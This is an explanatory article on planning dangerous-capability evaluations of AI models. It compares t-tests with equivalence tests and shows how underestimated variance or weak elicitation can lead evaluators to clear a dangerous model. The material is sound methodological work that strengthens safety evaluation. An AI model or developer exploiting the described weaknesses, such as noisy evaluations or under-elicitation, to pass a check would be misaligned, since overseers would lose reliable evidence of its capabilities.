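# Planning sample sizes for dangerous-capability evaluations when the variance is unknown: t-tests and equivalence tests

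## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation decide, and how can the decision be wrong?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests, usually before a new model is released. Some tests are automated tasks that a program scores. Others involve people, either experts who probe the model or volunteers in an uplift trial, which compares people who have access to an AI system with people who do not. A model may do well on a task once and badly the next time, so evaluators repeat the test. They need more repetitions when the scores vary more, but they usually have to choose the number before they have seen how much the scores vary.

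According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, a capability is dangerous when it removes or eases an obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment to someone without centrifuges has not brought that person much closer to a bomb. Evaluators therefore need a comparison, either with what people could already do using existing tools or with an earlier model whose risks they have examined.

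### Ruling a capability out

These evaluations often serve to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind typically uses them to argue that a model lacks the abilities that misuse would require, so no protective measures are necessary. The developer first decides at what level of capability misuse could occur, then ties that level to a measurable score. If the model scores below it, the developer can make what Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case and leave out precautions it would otherwise take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

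A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2.

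Anthropic would not have reached that answer from the scores alone. On both automated tests that it links to CB-2, the model passed a threshold that the company had set in advance as notable. The first test was to design RNA sequences, with eight attempts per model, and the model's average beat the 75th percentile of human participants. The second was to predict which altered virus shells would assemble properly, with eight attempts under each set of conditions. Anthropic regards both tests as necessary but insufficient signs of danger, and it based the CB-2 decision mainly on what people found when they worked with the model. They reported few new ideas, over-optimistic plans and mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about the judgement. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, expressed similar uncertainty when it judged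 that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

A statistical test could not replace this argument, but it can attach a known error rate to one part of it, the judgment that the difference between two sets of scores is too small to matter.

### Two mistakes with different costs

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. False clearance means concluding that a dangerous capability is absent when it is present. A false alarm means failing to clear a harmless model.

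Developers sometimes knowingly accept the risk of the second mistake. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the CB-1 threshold, and treats the model as if it does. If it does not, this is a false alarm, and the extra safeguards restrict users unnecessarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Those errors came from filters rather than an evaluation, but a developer that cannot clear a model keeps similar filters in place, and they hinder biologists with ordinary questions.

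A false alarm can do more harm than inconvenience. In cybersecurity, the same skills serve attack and defence, and CSIS warns against restricting capable models so tightly that defenders go without them. Still, a developer can loosen a filter when better evidence comes in. After a false clearance, there may be no filter, and the developer may learn of the mistake only after somebody has used the capability. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back.

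Behavioural scientists mostly guard against reporting an effect that does not exist. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers studying whether AI helps people to do harm should reverse this priority, because missing a real effect is worse in such a study than raising a false alarm.

False clearance can result from bad luck in the sample, but also from evaluators failing to bring out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71%. More runs of the first version would only have measured the 5% more precisely. Sample-size planning deals with luck and assumes that the test is a good one.

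### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer has a new model and a reference model that evaluators have already judged safe. The evaluators run each model n times on a suite of tasks scored from 0 to 100, where a run is one scored attempt at the whole suite. They have decided beforehand that a gain of 10 points over the reference would be dangerous (why 10 and not 5 is a hard question of its own). This 10-point threshold is the margin, the smallest difference that counts as dangerous. Anthropic used loosely similar reasoning in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it placed below CB-2 partly because the results differed "only modestly" from those of Mythos 5.1, and a margin would set a numerical limit on "modestly".

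A model's mean is its average score over its runs, and the evaluators want to estimate the gain, which is the new model's mean minus the reference model's. The standard deviation, σ, is roughly how far a single run typically falls from the mean. The evaluators plan on σ = 15 for both models, so if scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs land within 15 points of the mean. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. Here it describes how much the measured gain would vary if the evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times. With n runs per model, the standard error is σ√(2/n), with a 2 because both models contribute noise, so it takes four times as many runs to halve it.

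A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and α is the highest probability of this error that the evaluator will accept. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a type II error, and its probability is β. Power is 1 − β, the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. In the example, α is 5% and the target power is 80%. All tests are one-sided because only a gain in the dangerous direction matters.

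Real evaluations can have well under 80% power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulates eight well-known safety suites, which measure how often a model responds harmfully, to see whether they can distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with half that rate. At a one-sided 5% level, the power was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 59.3% for the best of the eight, which has 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Putting a ceiling on one model's harm rate is easier than comparing two models, and some of these suites are large enough for it.

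### How the two errors swap names

An evaluator could use either of two kinds of test to decide whether the new model is dangerous. The null hypothesis of a t-test is that there is no difference, which here means no gain, and the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from the data. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, so rejecting it supports the claim that the difference is negligible. When only one direction is dangerous, the evaluator can use a one-sided equivalence test, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test.

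The t-test is much more familiar than the equivalence test, but people often misread it. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no gain, and they may be just as compatible with a gain of 10 points. CSIS mentions a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on participants' completion of a multistage task. Whether such a result is reassuring depends on how large an effect the trial could have missed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following a non-significant result with an equivalence test before claiming safety.

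Because the null hypotheses differ, the same real-world mistake has a different name in each test:

| | t-test | One-sided equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The new model has no gain over the reference | The gain is 10 points or more |
| When the evaluator clears the model | The null hypothesis survives | The null hypothesis falls |
| False clearance (true gain of 10 points) | Type II error, planned at 20% | Type I error, set at 5% |
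| False alarm (true gain of zero) | Type I error, set at 5% | Type II error, planned at 20% |

*Validation of automatic passenger counting* (Siebert and Ellenberger, 2019) describes the same swap in public transport, where companies divide ticket revenue using counts from automatic passenger counters. It calls the risk of accepting a biased counter the user's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the manufacturer's risk. The user's risk, which corresponds to the safety risk in a capability evaluation, is β in a t-test and α in an equivalence test. A low type II error rate therefore limits the safety risk only in a t-test, because in an equivalence test it limits the manufacturer's risk.

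An evaluator sets α directly by choosing the cutoff. The value of β depends on the number of runs and on how much the scores actually vary, so a planned β of 20% is a forecast.

### Where 28 runs come from

The number of runs that each model needs is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gain the evaluators want to be able to detect, 10 points, and σ is the planned standard deviation, 15 points. The two z values come from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. 95% of the curve lies below $z_{1-\alpha}$, which is 1.645, and 80% lies below $z_{1-\beta}$, which is 0.842.

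The formula follows from requiring one cutoff to meet two conditions. In the t-test, if the true gain is zero, the measured gain should exceed the cutoff only 5% of the time, which puts the cutoff 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the true gain is 10 points, the measured gain should exceed the cutoff 80% of the time, which puts the cutoff 0.842 standard errors below 10. Both conditions hold only if 10 points equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Writing the standard error as σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

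With the example's figures, the squared sum of the z values is 6.18 and σ²/δ² is 225/100 = 2.25, so n = 2 × 6.18 × 2.25 = 27.8. This rounds up to 28 runs per model, or 56 in all. The standard error is then 4.0 points, and the t-test flags the new model if its measured gain is above 6.6. The one-sided equivalence test also needs 28 runs per model for 80% power to clear a model whose true gain is zero, because the formula adds the same two z values regardless of which mistake each one guards against.

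It is easy to leave out the second z value, and the planned sample is then too small. Siebert and Ellenberger found that a German industry recommendation for passenger counters had in effect done this, because its sample-size rule took no account of type II error. A counter with an error at the permitted limit had a 50% chance of passing, even when the planners had guessed the standard deviation correctly. In the AI example, the same omission would reduce the plan to 13 runs per model, and the t-test would miss a 10-point gain almost half the time. With eight runs per model, the number of attempts in Anthropic's RNA task, the test would miss the gain 62% of the time. (Anthropic compared average scores with human results there and did not rely on a t-test.) Vaccaro and colleagues set a stricter standard of at least 95% power at α = 5%, which would take 49 runs per model.

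All figures in the example, here and in later sections, use the normal approximation, which treats σ as known. A t-test uses an estimate of σ and the slightly wider t distribution, which would raise the 28 runs to 29.

Estimating σ after the runs is too late for planning the sample size. Evaluators choose α, the target power and δ, but σ is a property of the models and the tasks, and nobody knows it before the new model has run. Scores from an older model are only a rough guide, because the spread can change with the model and with the instructions it gets. Anthropic saw slightly less variation between runs in Mythos 5.1's RNA designs than in those of earlier models. When it gave Mythos 5.1 reports of earlier attempts to build on, the prediction scores varied more between runs than they had without the reports. The required number of runs grows with the square of σ, so a standard deviation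 of 30 instead of 15 would raise it from 28 to 112 per model. If evaluators plan only 28 runs because they guessed σ too low, their t-test is more likely to miss a dangerous gain than they intended.

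## What happens to a t-test when the standard deviation was underestimated?

Suppose evaluators planned on a standard deviation of 15 points, ran each model 28 times, and found that the scores varied more than expected. They used the 15-point figure only to choose the number of runs. The t-test estimates the standard deviation from the observed scores.

Underestimating the standard deviation doesn't change the false alarm rate. The evaluators flag the new model if its measured gain is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. When scores vary more, the standard error is larger and so is the cutoff, so a model with no true gain still has only a 5% chance of being flagged. But a gain of 10 points is as dangerous as before, and the higher cutoff makes a model with that gain more likely to go unflagged.

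### The false-clearance rate

If a model's true gain is δ, its measured gain follows a bell curve centred on δ, with the standard error (SE) as its standard deviation. The evaluators clear the model when the measured gain is below the cutoff, $z_{1-\alpha}$ × SE. Counted in standard errors from the centre of the curve, the cutoff is at $z_{1-\alpha} - \delta/SE$. The probability of false clearance is therefore

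$$P(\text{false clearance}) = \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha} - \frac{\delta}{SE}\right), \qquad SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x. With n stuck at 28, the standard error grows in proportion to σ. Under the plan, δ/SE is 10/4.01 = 2.49, and the formula gives Φ(1.645 − 2.49) = Φ(−0.85), or 20%, as the evaluators intended. If σ is really 30, the standard error doubles, δ/SE falls to 1.25, and the result is Φ(0.40), or 65%.

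| True standard deviation | Standard error | Cutoff for flagging | False clearance at a true gain of 10 | Runs per model that would have kept it at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (as planned) | 4.0 | 6.6 | 20% | 28 |
| 22.5 (1.5 times the plan) | 6.0 | 9.9 | 49% | 63 |
| 30 (2 times) | 8.0 | 13.2 | 65% | 112 |
| 45 (3 times) | 12.0 | 19.8 | 79% | 251 |

The cutoffs explain the error rates. At a standard deviation of 22.5, the cutoff is almost exactly 10 points, so a model with a true gain of 10 is about as likely to land below it as above. At 30, the evaluators would clear a model whose *measured* gain was 13 points, although they had decided beforehand that 10 was dangerous. (Estimating σ from the data, as a real t-test does, adds a percentage point at most.)

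If the evaluators had kept the cutoff at 6.6 points regardless of the data, a true standard deviation of 30 would have raised both error rates, to 34% for false clearance and 21% for false alarms. The t-test holds the false alarm rate at 5%, so only the false-clearance rate rises, even though false clearance is the more serious mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

The underestimate is also easy to overlook, because a non-significant result looks the same whether the scores were steady or noisy. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, call reporting such a result as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Evaluators will notice the underestimate if they compare the standard deviation in their data with the one in their plan, but someone who reads only "no significant gain over the reference model" will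 miss it.

### How often planners guess too low

Medical researchers face the same planning problem, and several surveys have compared their planned standard deviations with the observed ones. Vickers (2003), in *Underpowering in randomized trials reporting a sample size calculation*, looked at trials in four major journals. The observed standard deviation was larger than planned for 80% of the outcomes, and about a quarter of the trials needed five times as many patients as planned. Since the required number grows with σ², that corresponds to a standard deviation about 2.2 times the planned value. With an error that large, the t-test in the AI example would clear a dangerous model 70% of the time.

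Later surveys did not find such a strong tendency to guess low. Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues, in *Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 215 trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. For 145 of these trials, they could compare the planners' assumption about the control group with the actual result. The assumption was off by more than 30% in 31% of the 145 trials and by more than 50% in 17%, but it was too high about as often as too low. Most of the assumptions were about how often an event such as death or recovery would occur. In the trials that needed a standard deviation, the typical planned value was slightly too high, although in a quarter of them the actual value was at least 24% above the planned one.

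*Assessing variability and uncertainty in orthopedic randomized controlled trials* (Raittio and Reito, 2020) compared observed with planned standard deviations in the 62 trials that allowed the comparison. The median ratio of observed to planned was 1.0, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.76 to 1.32. The planners showed no general tendency to underestimate, but in a quarter of the trials the standard deviation was at least 32% larger than planned. An error of that size would double the false-clearance rate in the AI example, to 40%.

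Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, calculated how errors in the assumed standard deviation affect power. They fitted a distribution to the errors in the 21 standard deviations that Charles and colleagues had been able to check, then drew 10,000 errors from it for simulated trials with a planned power of 80%. Although the average error was zero, 23% of the trials had a real power below 60%, and 41% had more than 90%. Planning for 90% power reduced the share below 60% to about 13%. They acknowledge that 21 trials are not many to base a distribution on.

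They also describe a real case that matches the second row of the table. Researchers comparing two low-fat diets assumed that participants' cholesterol would have a standard deviation of 0.52 mmol/L, and recruited 60 people per group. The observed standard deviation was 0.78, 1.5 times as large. If the diets differed by as much as the researchers had assumed, the trial had a 45% chance of detecting the difference, and they would have needed 142 people per group to raise that to 80%.

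Overestimates and underestimates of the standard deviation partly cancel out on average. If the true standard deviation were 40% above the plan in half of all evaluations and 40% below it in the other half, the average false-clearance rate in the example would be 23%, only slightly above the planned 20%. But almost all the false clearances would come from the half with the higher standard deviation, where the rate is 45%, so an evaluator deciding about one model could face a risk well above the average.

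These surveys cover medicine, and AI evaluators may guess the standard deviation better or worse than doctors do. But some of the causes of error that Tavernier and Giraudeau suggest apply to both. Planners treat a standard deviation from a small earlier study as exact, or they take it from a pilot at a single hospital, where patients are more alike than in a trial at twenty hospitals. An evaluator who pilots a task with one prompt and one set of tools, then varies both in the main evaluation, makes much the same mistake.

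### How large the error can become

People sometimes say that the type II error of a t-test can grow arbitrarily large when the planned standard deviation is too small. Taken literally, this is wrong. A probability cannot exceed 1, and this one does not even get that far. As σ grows, δ/SE shrinks towards zero, and the false-clearance rate approaches $\Phi(z_{1-\alpha})$, which is 1 − α, or 95% in the example. It never goes higher because the t-test flags 5% of models even when the scores carry no information at all. An evaluator at that point could save the cost of the runs by rolling a twenty-sided die and flagging the model on a 1. (The example itself stops at just over 80%, since scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50.)

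Evaluators who use a t-test cannot guarantee a false-clearance rate below 95% when the standard deviation is unknown, because a large enough standard deviation will push the rate above any lower limit they set. *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* (Lehmann, 1959) shows that this holds regardless of the sample size. Extra runs raise the standard deviation the test can tolerate, but only slowly. With 2,800 runs per model instead of 28, the false-clearance rate would stay at or below 20% for standard deviations up to ten times the planned value, but at twenty times the planned value it would be 65%.

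The t-test can guarantee a false clearance rate below 20% for every possible σ only if the evaluator sets α to 80%, since the limit of that rate is 1 − α. This is a poor tradeoff, because the test would then flag four out of five models that have no gain.

### Why a better test of "no difference" would not help

If the number of measurements is fixed in advance, no useful test can detect a 10-point gain equally well at every standard deviation, so replacing the t-test with a cleverer test would not solve the problem. Dantzig (1940) proved this in *On the Non-Existence of Tests of "Student's" Hypothesis*. "Student" was the pen name of William Gosset, who devised the t-test, and his hypothesis is that normally distributed measurements with an unknown standard deviation, σ, have some particular mean. The only tests of this hypothesis whose power is independent of σ are useless ones, such as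 rolling a twenty-sided die, which have the same chance of rejecting the hypothesis whether it is true or false.

Dantzig's theorem concerns a single mean, but the evaluators are comparing two. Chapman (1950), in *Some two Sample Tests*, notes that the theorem extends easily to two means, even when the groups have different standard deviations, as the scores of two AI models well might.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that any given rule flags models on the basis of 28 runs each, and that its chance of flagging a model does not depend on σ. As σ increases, the scores of a model with a 10-point gain become harder to distinguish from those of a model with no gain, because the gain becomes small relative to the noise. The rule's chances of flagging the two models must therefore get closer together. But neither chance changes with σ, so the two must always have been equal, which means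 the rule cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

The same reasoning rules out a weaker requirement than constant power, namely that power never drop below 80%. If the rule flags harmless models at most 5% of the time for every σ, its chance of flagging a dangerous model must fall to 5% or less as σ grows. This is because, when σ is large enough, the two distributions are, in Lehmann's words, "practically indistinguishable".

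There is little room for improvement at ordinary values of σ either. Lehmann proves that when scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the t-test is the most powerful test among those that flag models with a gain at least as often as models without one. Knowing σ exactly would not help much, because the percentages in the table were already calculated with σ known, and no test with a 5% false alarm rate can beat them. When σ is 30, 28 runs contain too little information about a 10-point gain, whichever method of analysis the evaluators use.

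The theorem leaves some ways out, one of which is to stop fixing the number of runs in advance. Linnik's *On the Elimination of Nuisance Parameters in Statistical Problems* recounts that Charles Stein showed in 1945 that the difficulty disappears if early results determine how many more measurements to take. Linnik also notes that a test can have power independent of σ if the researcher states the effect in standard deviations instead of points, as researchers often do when planning. This exception is less useful than it looks, because how far a model's help takes somebody towards a weapon does not depend on how much its scores vary between runs. If the evaluators had defined danger as a gain of two thirds of a standard deviation, 28 runs would have given them 80% power at any σ, but at a standard deviation of 30 the gain they counted as dangerous would have doubled to 20 points.

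The theorem also concerns only power, so a test can still have a fixed type I error rate. The t-test's rate is 5% at every σ, but this controls false alarms rather than missed effects.

### What happens with too many runs

Planners can also overestimate the standard deviation, or do more runs than they need because automated tasks are cheap. Suppose σ turns out to be 7.5, half the planned value. With 28 runs per model, the standard error is 2.0 points and the cutoff is 3.3. The t-test then misses a model with a true gain of 10 points less than once in 2,000 evaluations. But it also has an 80% chance of flagging a model with a true gain of 5 points, only half of what the evaluators consider dangerous. If σ is 15 as planned but they do 2,800 runs per model, they will flag a gain of 1 point 80% of the time.

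The false alarm rate is still 5% in all these cases, but only for a model whose true gain is exactly zero. Two different models will rarely have exactly the same average, and with enough runs a t-test will detect even a small gain. Tavernier and Giraudeau raise the same objection to oversized medical trials, which can find statistically significant effects that no patient would notice. A developer whose model is one point better than the reference would have reason to prefer a small, noisy evaluation, because it is less likely to detect the difference.

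More precise data should make it easier to conclude that a difference is small, but with a t-test they make it harder, because the measured difference has to be closer to zero to count as non-significant. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) argue in *The Abuse of Power* that this disqualifies the t-test as a way of showing that a difference is negligible, even when researchers have made sure that it has enough power.

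Two evaluations with a standard deviation of 15 points show the effect. In the first, the evaluators do 28 runs per model and measure a gain of 6 points. This is below the cutoff of 6.6, so they clear the model. But the upper 95% confidence bound, the largest true gain that the data do not reject at the 5% level, is 6 + 6.6 = 12.6 points, so a dangerous gain is still quite possible. In the second, they do 112 runs per model and measure a gain of 4 points. This is above the cutoff, which is now 3.3, so they flag the model, even though the upper bound of 7.3 points rules out a gain of 10 and the model is very probably not dangerous.

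### Why calculating the power afterwards does not help

After a non-significant result, the evaluators may wonder whether their test had enough power. Many researchers try to find out by calculating the "observed power", which is the probability of a significant result if the true gain and standard deviation equal the measured ones. They reason that if the observed power is high, the test would have found a real effect, so there probably is none. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after an experiment, and at least two journals had a policy of asking for them.

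Observed power cannot support this reasoning, because it is only the p-value in another form. The p-value is the probability of measuring a gain at least as large as the one observed if the true gain is zero. If the measured gain is $z_{obs}$ standard errors above zero, then

$$p = 1 - \Phi(z_{obs}), \qquad \text{observed power} = \Phi(z_{obs} - z_{1-\alpha})$$

so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. A result right at the 5% level has an observed power of 50%, and in a one-sided test like the evaluators', every non-significant result has less. The reassuring combination of a non-significant result and a high observed power never occurs.

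The reasoning also ranks results in the wrong order. Suppose σ was 30, so the standard error with 28 runs is 8.0. A measured gain of 10 points gives a p-value of 11% and an observed power of 35%. A measured gain of 3 points gives a p-value of 35% and an observed power of 10%. Neither is significant. If higher observed power were stronger evidence of no effect, the model that gained 10 points would look more harmless than the one that gained 3. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

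It makes more sense to calculate power from the measured standard deviation and the 10-point margin, which the evaluators chose before they saw any data. They then learn that, at a standard deviation of 30, their power to detect a 10-point gain was 35% instead of the planned 80%. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) warns against extending the criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection, and against assuming that analyses done beforehand are always sound. That seems fair, because the planned 80% rested on a guess about σ that the data have since corrected. A recalculated power this low is a good reason to distrust a null result and to plan more runs next time.

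High recalculated power is not a good reason to trust a null result. Hoenig and Heisey give an example in which an experiment measures an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, which just misses significance in a two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data are compatible with an effect of 4. But the test would have had a 97% chance of reaching significance if the true effect were 4, so judging by power alone, the null result would make an effect of 4 seem very unlikely. The power calculation is misleading because it covers all the results the experiment might have produced and ignores the one it did produce, which was almost significant.

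The evaluators can use the confidence interval to check whether they have ruled out a gain of 10 points. If they measured a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 8.0, the upper bound is 3 + 13.2 = 16.2 points, so they have not. Raittio and Reito made this check on 66 orthopaedic trials that had reported no significant difference. In 42% of them, the interval included the difference that the researchers had designed the trial to detect. Guesses about the standard deviation were right on average in this field, so poor guesses were not the main reason. Raittio and Reito suspect that the planners had hoped for unrealistically large differences and so recruited too few patients.

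Hoenig and Heisey think researchers took up these power calculations because they worked on matters such as product safety and environmental damage, and understandably wanted protection against missing a harmful effect. But out of habit they kept testing the hypothesis of no difference, and then tried to get that protection from a power calculation afterwards.

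## Why does an equivalence test keep the risk of false clearance bounded?

Evaluators who want protection against missing a dangerous gain can get it from the test itself, if they make danger the null hypothesis. Let θ be the new model's true gain over the reference and Δ the margin, which is 10 points in the example (the δ of the earlier formulas). The hypotheses of a one-sided equivalence test are

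$$H_0:\ \theta \ge \Delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \theta < \Delta$$

The evaluators presume that the model is dangerous and clear it only if their data would be very unlikely if that were true. Failing to clear the model does not show that it is dangerous. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) explains the same issue for generic drugs. When a study fails to show that a generic matches the original, we cannot conclude that the two differ, and a further study may still show that they match.

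### The rule for clearing a model

After running each model n times, the evaluators calculate the measured gain D and estimate its standard error as $\widehat{SE} = s\sqrt{2/n}$, where s is the standard deviation they estimate from both models' scores. They clear the new model if

$$D < \Delta - t \times \widehat{SE}$$

Here t is the value that Student's t distribution exceeds 5% of the time. This distribution looks like the bell curve but has heavier tails to allow for the error in estimating σ. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, 2n − 2, which measure how much data went into the estimate of σ. With 28 runs per model, there are 54 degrees of freedom and t is 1.674. If s is 15, the standard error is 4.0 and the evaluators clear the model if its measured gain is below 10 − 6.7 = 3.3 points. The rest of the example uses the normal approximation, which replaces t with 1.645 and gives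 a cutoff of 10 − 6.6 = 3.4 points.

Rearranging gives $D + t \times \widehat{SE} < \Delta$, so the upper 95% confidence bound must lie below the margin. This reverses both of the t-test's odd verdicts. The evaluators who measured a gain of 6 points in 28 runs per model can no longer clear the model, because their upper bound was 12.6. Those who measured 4 points in 112 runs can now clear it, because their upper bound was 7.3.

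### Why the standard deviation drops out

Suppose the new model's true gain is exactly Δ, the smallest gain that counts as dangerous. The evaluators clear it if

$$T = \frac{D - \Delta}{\widehat{SE}}$$

is below −t. If scores are normally distributed, D − Δ equals σ√(2/n) × Z, where Z follows the standard normal distribution. The estimate s equals σ√(W/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom and W follows the chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on ν but not on σ. Therefore

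$$T = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}\; Z}{\sigma\sqrt{W/\nu}\;\sqrt{2/n}} = \frac{Z}{\sqrt{W/\nu}}$$

and σ cancels. Z and W are independent, and for independent Z and W this ratio is the definition of Student's t distribution. Its chance of falling below −t is 5%, whether σ is 15, 30 or 300 and whatever the evaluators assumed when they planned the runs. When the noise doubles, the measured gain typically strays twice as far below 10, but the rule also requires it to be twice as far below 10 before anyone clears the model.

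The risk falls as the true gain rises above Δ, because the numerator of T then contains an extra positive term, (θ − Δ)/SE, which makes T less likely to fall below −t. With 28 runs per model and σ = 15, a model with a true gain of 15 points has a 0.2% chance of false clearance. If σ is 30, the chance is 1.2%. It keeps rising as σ grows but never exceeds 5%, and the same limit holds for every dangerous model.

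In the t-test, σ cancels in the same way, but at a gain of zero, so the test fixes the false alarm rate instead. Dantzig's theorem still applies to the equivalence test. The test's power, which is the chance of clearing a harmless model, depends on σ, so more noise produces more false alarms.

The number of runs does not affect the bound, because t already allows for it. But evaluators with few runs have to take t from Student's distribution. If they used 1.645 instead, the false-clearance rate would be 5.3% with 28 runs per model, 6.1% with eight and nearly 9% with three. Real evaluations may not satisfy the proof's assumptions of normal scores, independent runs and the same σ for both models.

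### What noise does to each test

The table shows the highest measured gain at which evaluators would clear a model under each test, with 28 runs per model and α = 5%.

| True standard deviation | t-test: clear below | Equivalence test: clear below | False clearance at a true gain of 10, t-test | False clearance at a true gain of 10, equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | under 0.1% | 5% |
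| 15 (as planned) | 6.6 | 3.4 | 20% | 5% |
| 22.5 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 49% | 5% |
| 30 | 13.2 | −3.2 | 65% | 5% |
| 45 | 19.8 | −9.8 | 79% | 5% |

In both tests the evaluators put an interval around the measured gain, and more noise makes the interval wider. With a t-test they clear the model if the interval reaches down to zero, which is more likely when the interval is wide. With an equivalence test the whole interval has to stay below 10, so more noise makes the model harder to clear. At a standard deviation of 30, the new model would have to score at least 3.2 points worse than the reference to be cleared this way.

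Only at a standard deviation of 7.5 does the t-test have the lower false-clearance rate, because there it is stricter than the margin requires.

Schuirmann gives an example with drugs where a difference of up to 20 units in either direction is acceptable and the study has 10 degrees of freedom. Suppose the measured difference is 10 units. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant, so the drug passes under the then-standard t-test approach. With a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the same drug fails, even though there is much better evidence that the true difference is within the limits. An equivalence test reverses both results, because it requires a measured difference below 9.1 when the standard error is 6 but allows one as large as 16.4 when the standard error is 2.

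DPAG, the physiology department at Oxford University, summarises Tomek and colleagues as arguing that under equivalence testing, a small or noisy study usually gives an inconclusive result rather than a finding of no difference. A developer whose model has a small, harmless gain therefore no longer benefits from a noisy evaluation, and has a reason to pay for more runs and remove sources of noise.

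### Ruling out a difference in both directions

A generic drug can be too weak or too strong, so regulators need to rule out both. Schuirmann's method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). For limits of −Δ and +Δ, the researcher tests one null hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower and another that it is +Δ or higher, each at level α. The researcher may call the drugs equivalent only after rejecting both.

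TOST can use the full α in each of its two tests. Running two tests usually calls for a stricter α in each because there are two chances of a mistake, but in TOST the researcher must reject both hypotheses to conclude equivalence. If the true difference is exactly +Δ, the chance of rejecting both cannot exceed the chance of rejecting the upper one, which is α.

The researcher gets the same answer by checking whether a confidence interval lies wholly between the limits. With α = 5%, this is the 90% interval rather than the 95% interval, because it leaves out 5% at each end, and each end corresponds to one of the two tests.

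A dangerous-capability evaluation needs only the upper test. TOST would not clear a new model that scores far below the reference, even though such a model is not dangerous. Other AI evaluations need both tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies models that developers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run, often claiming that almost nothing was lost. People usually check such claims by testing for a difference from the original model. A small enough evaluation will rarely detect one even if it exists, so the paper uses TOST and requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin declared in advance.

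*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, has the opposite problem. With more than 11,000 paired trials, a test for any difference from guessing would detect effects far too small to matter. The paper reports the smallest margin at which both one-sided tests would reject, so readers who disagree about the margin can each apply their own. In the AI example, that figure would be the upper confidence bound, 12.6 points in one evaluation and 7.3 in the other. But evaluators deciding whether to clear a model still need to fix a margin beforehand. If they always chose one just above the bound they saw, such as 13 after seeing 12.6, they would clear every model, and the risk of false clearance would no longer be limited to 5%.

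TOST is stricter than it needs to be when the data are very noisy. If the 90% interval is wider than the distance between the limits, it cannot fit between them. In Schuirmann's example, this happens once the standard error exceeds 11.04, and the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is then zero. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more lenient test, which uses the difference between the two p-values, while TOST uses the larger one. Schuirmann illustrates the problem with this test using an invented study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40. The data are far too weak to rule out a large difference in either direction, but the lenient test gives 0.04 and declares equivalence. With enough noise, it would declare equivalence even for measured differences outside the limits. Schuirmann objects that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have no chance of showing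 equivalence.

### Adding a power requirement to the t-test

Evaluators could try keeping the t-test but not trusting it when the data are too noisy, as drug researchers did for years. Under what Schuirmann calls the power approach, those researchers accepted a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence only if the test, judging by the observed standard deviation, would have had at least 80% power to detect a difference at the limit. In the AI example, evaluators using this rule would clear no model when the observed standard deviation was above about 15.

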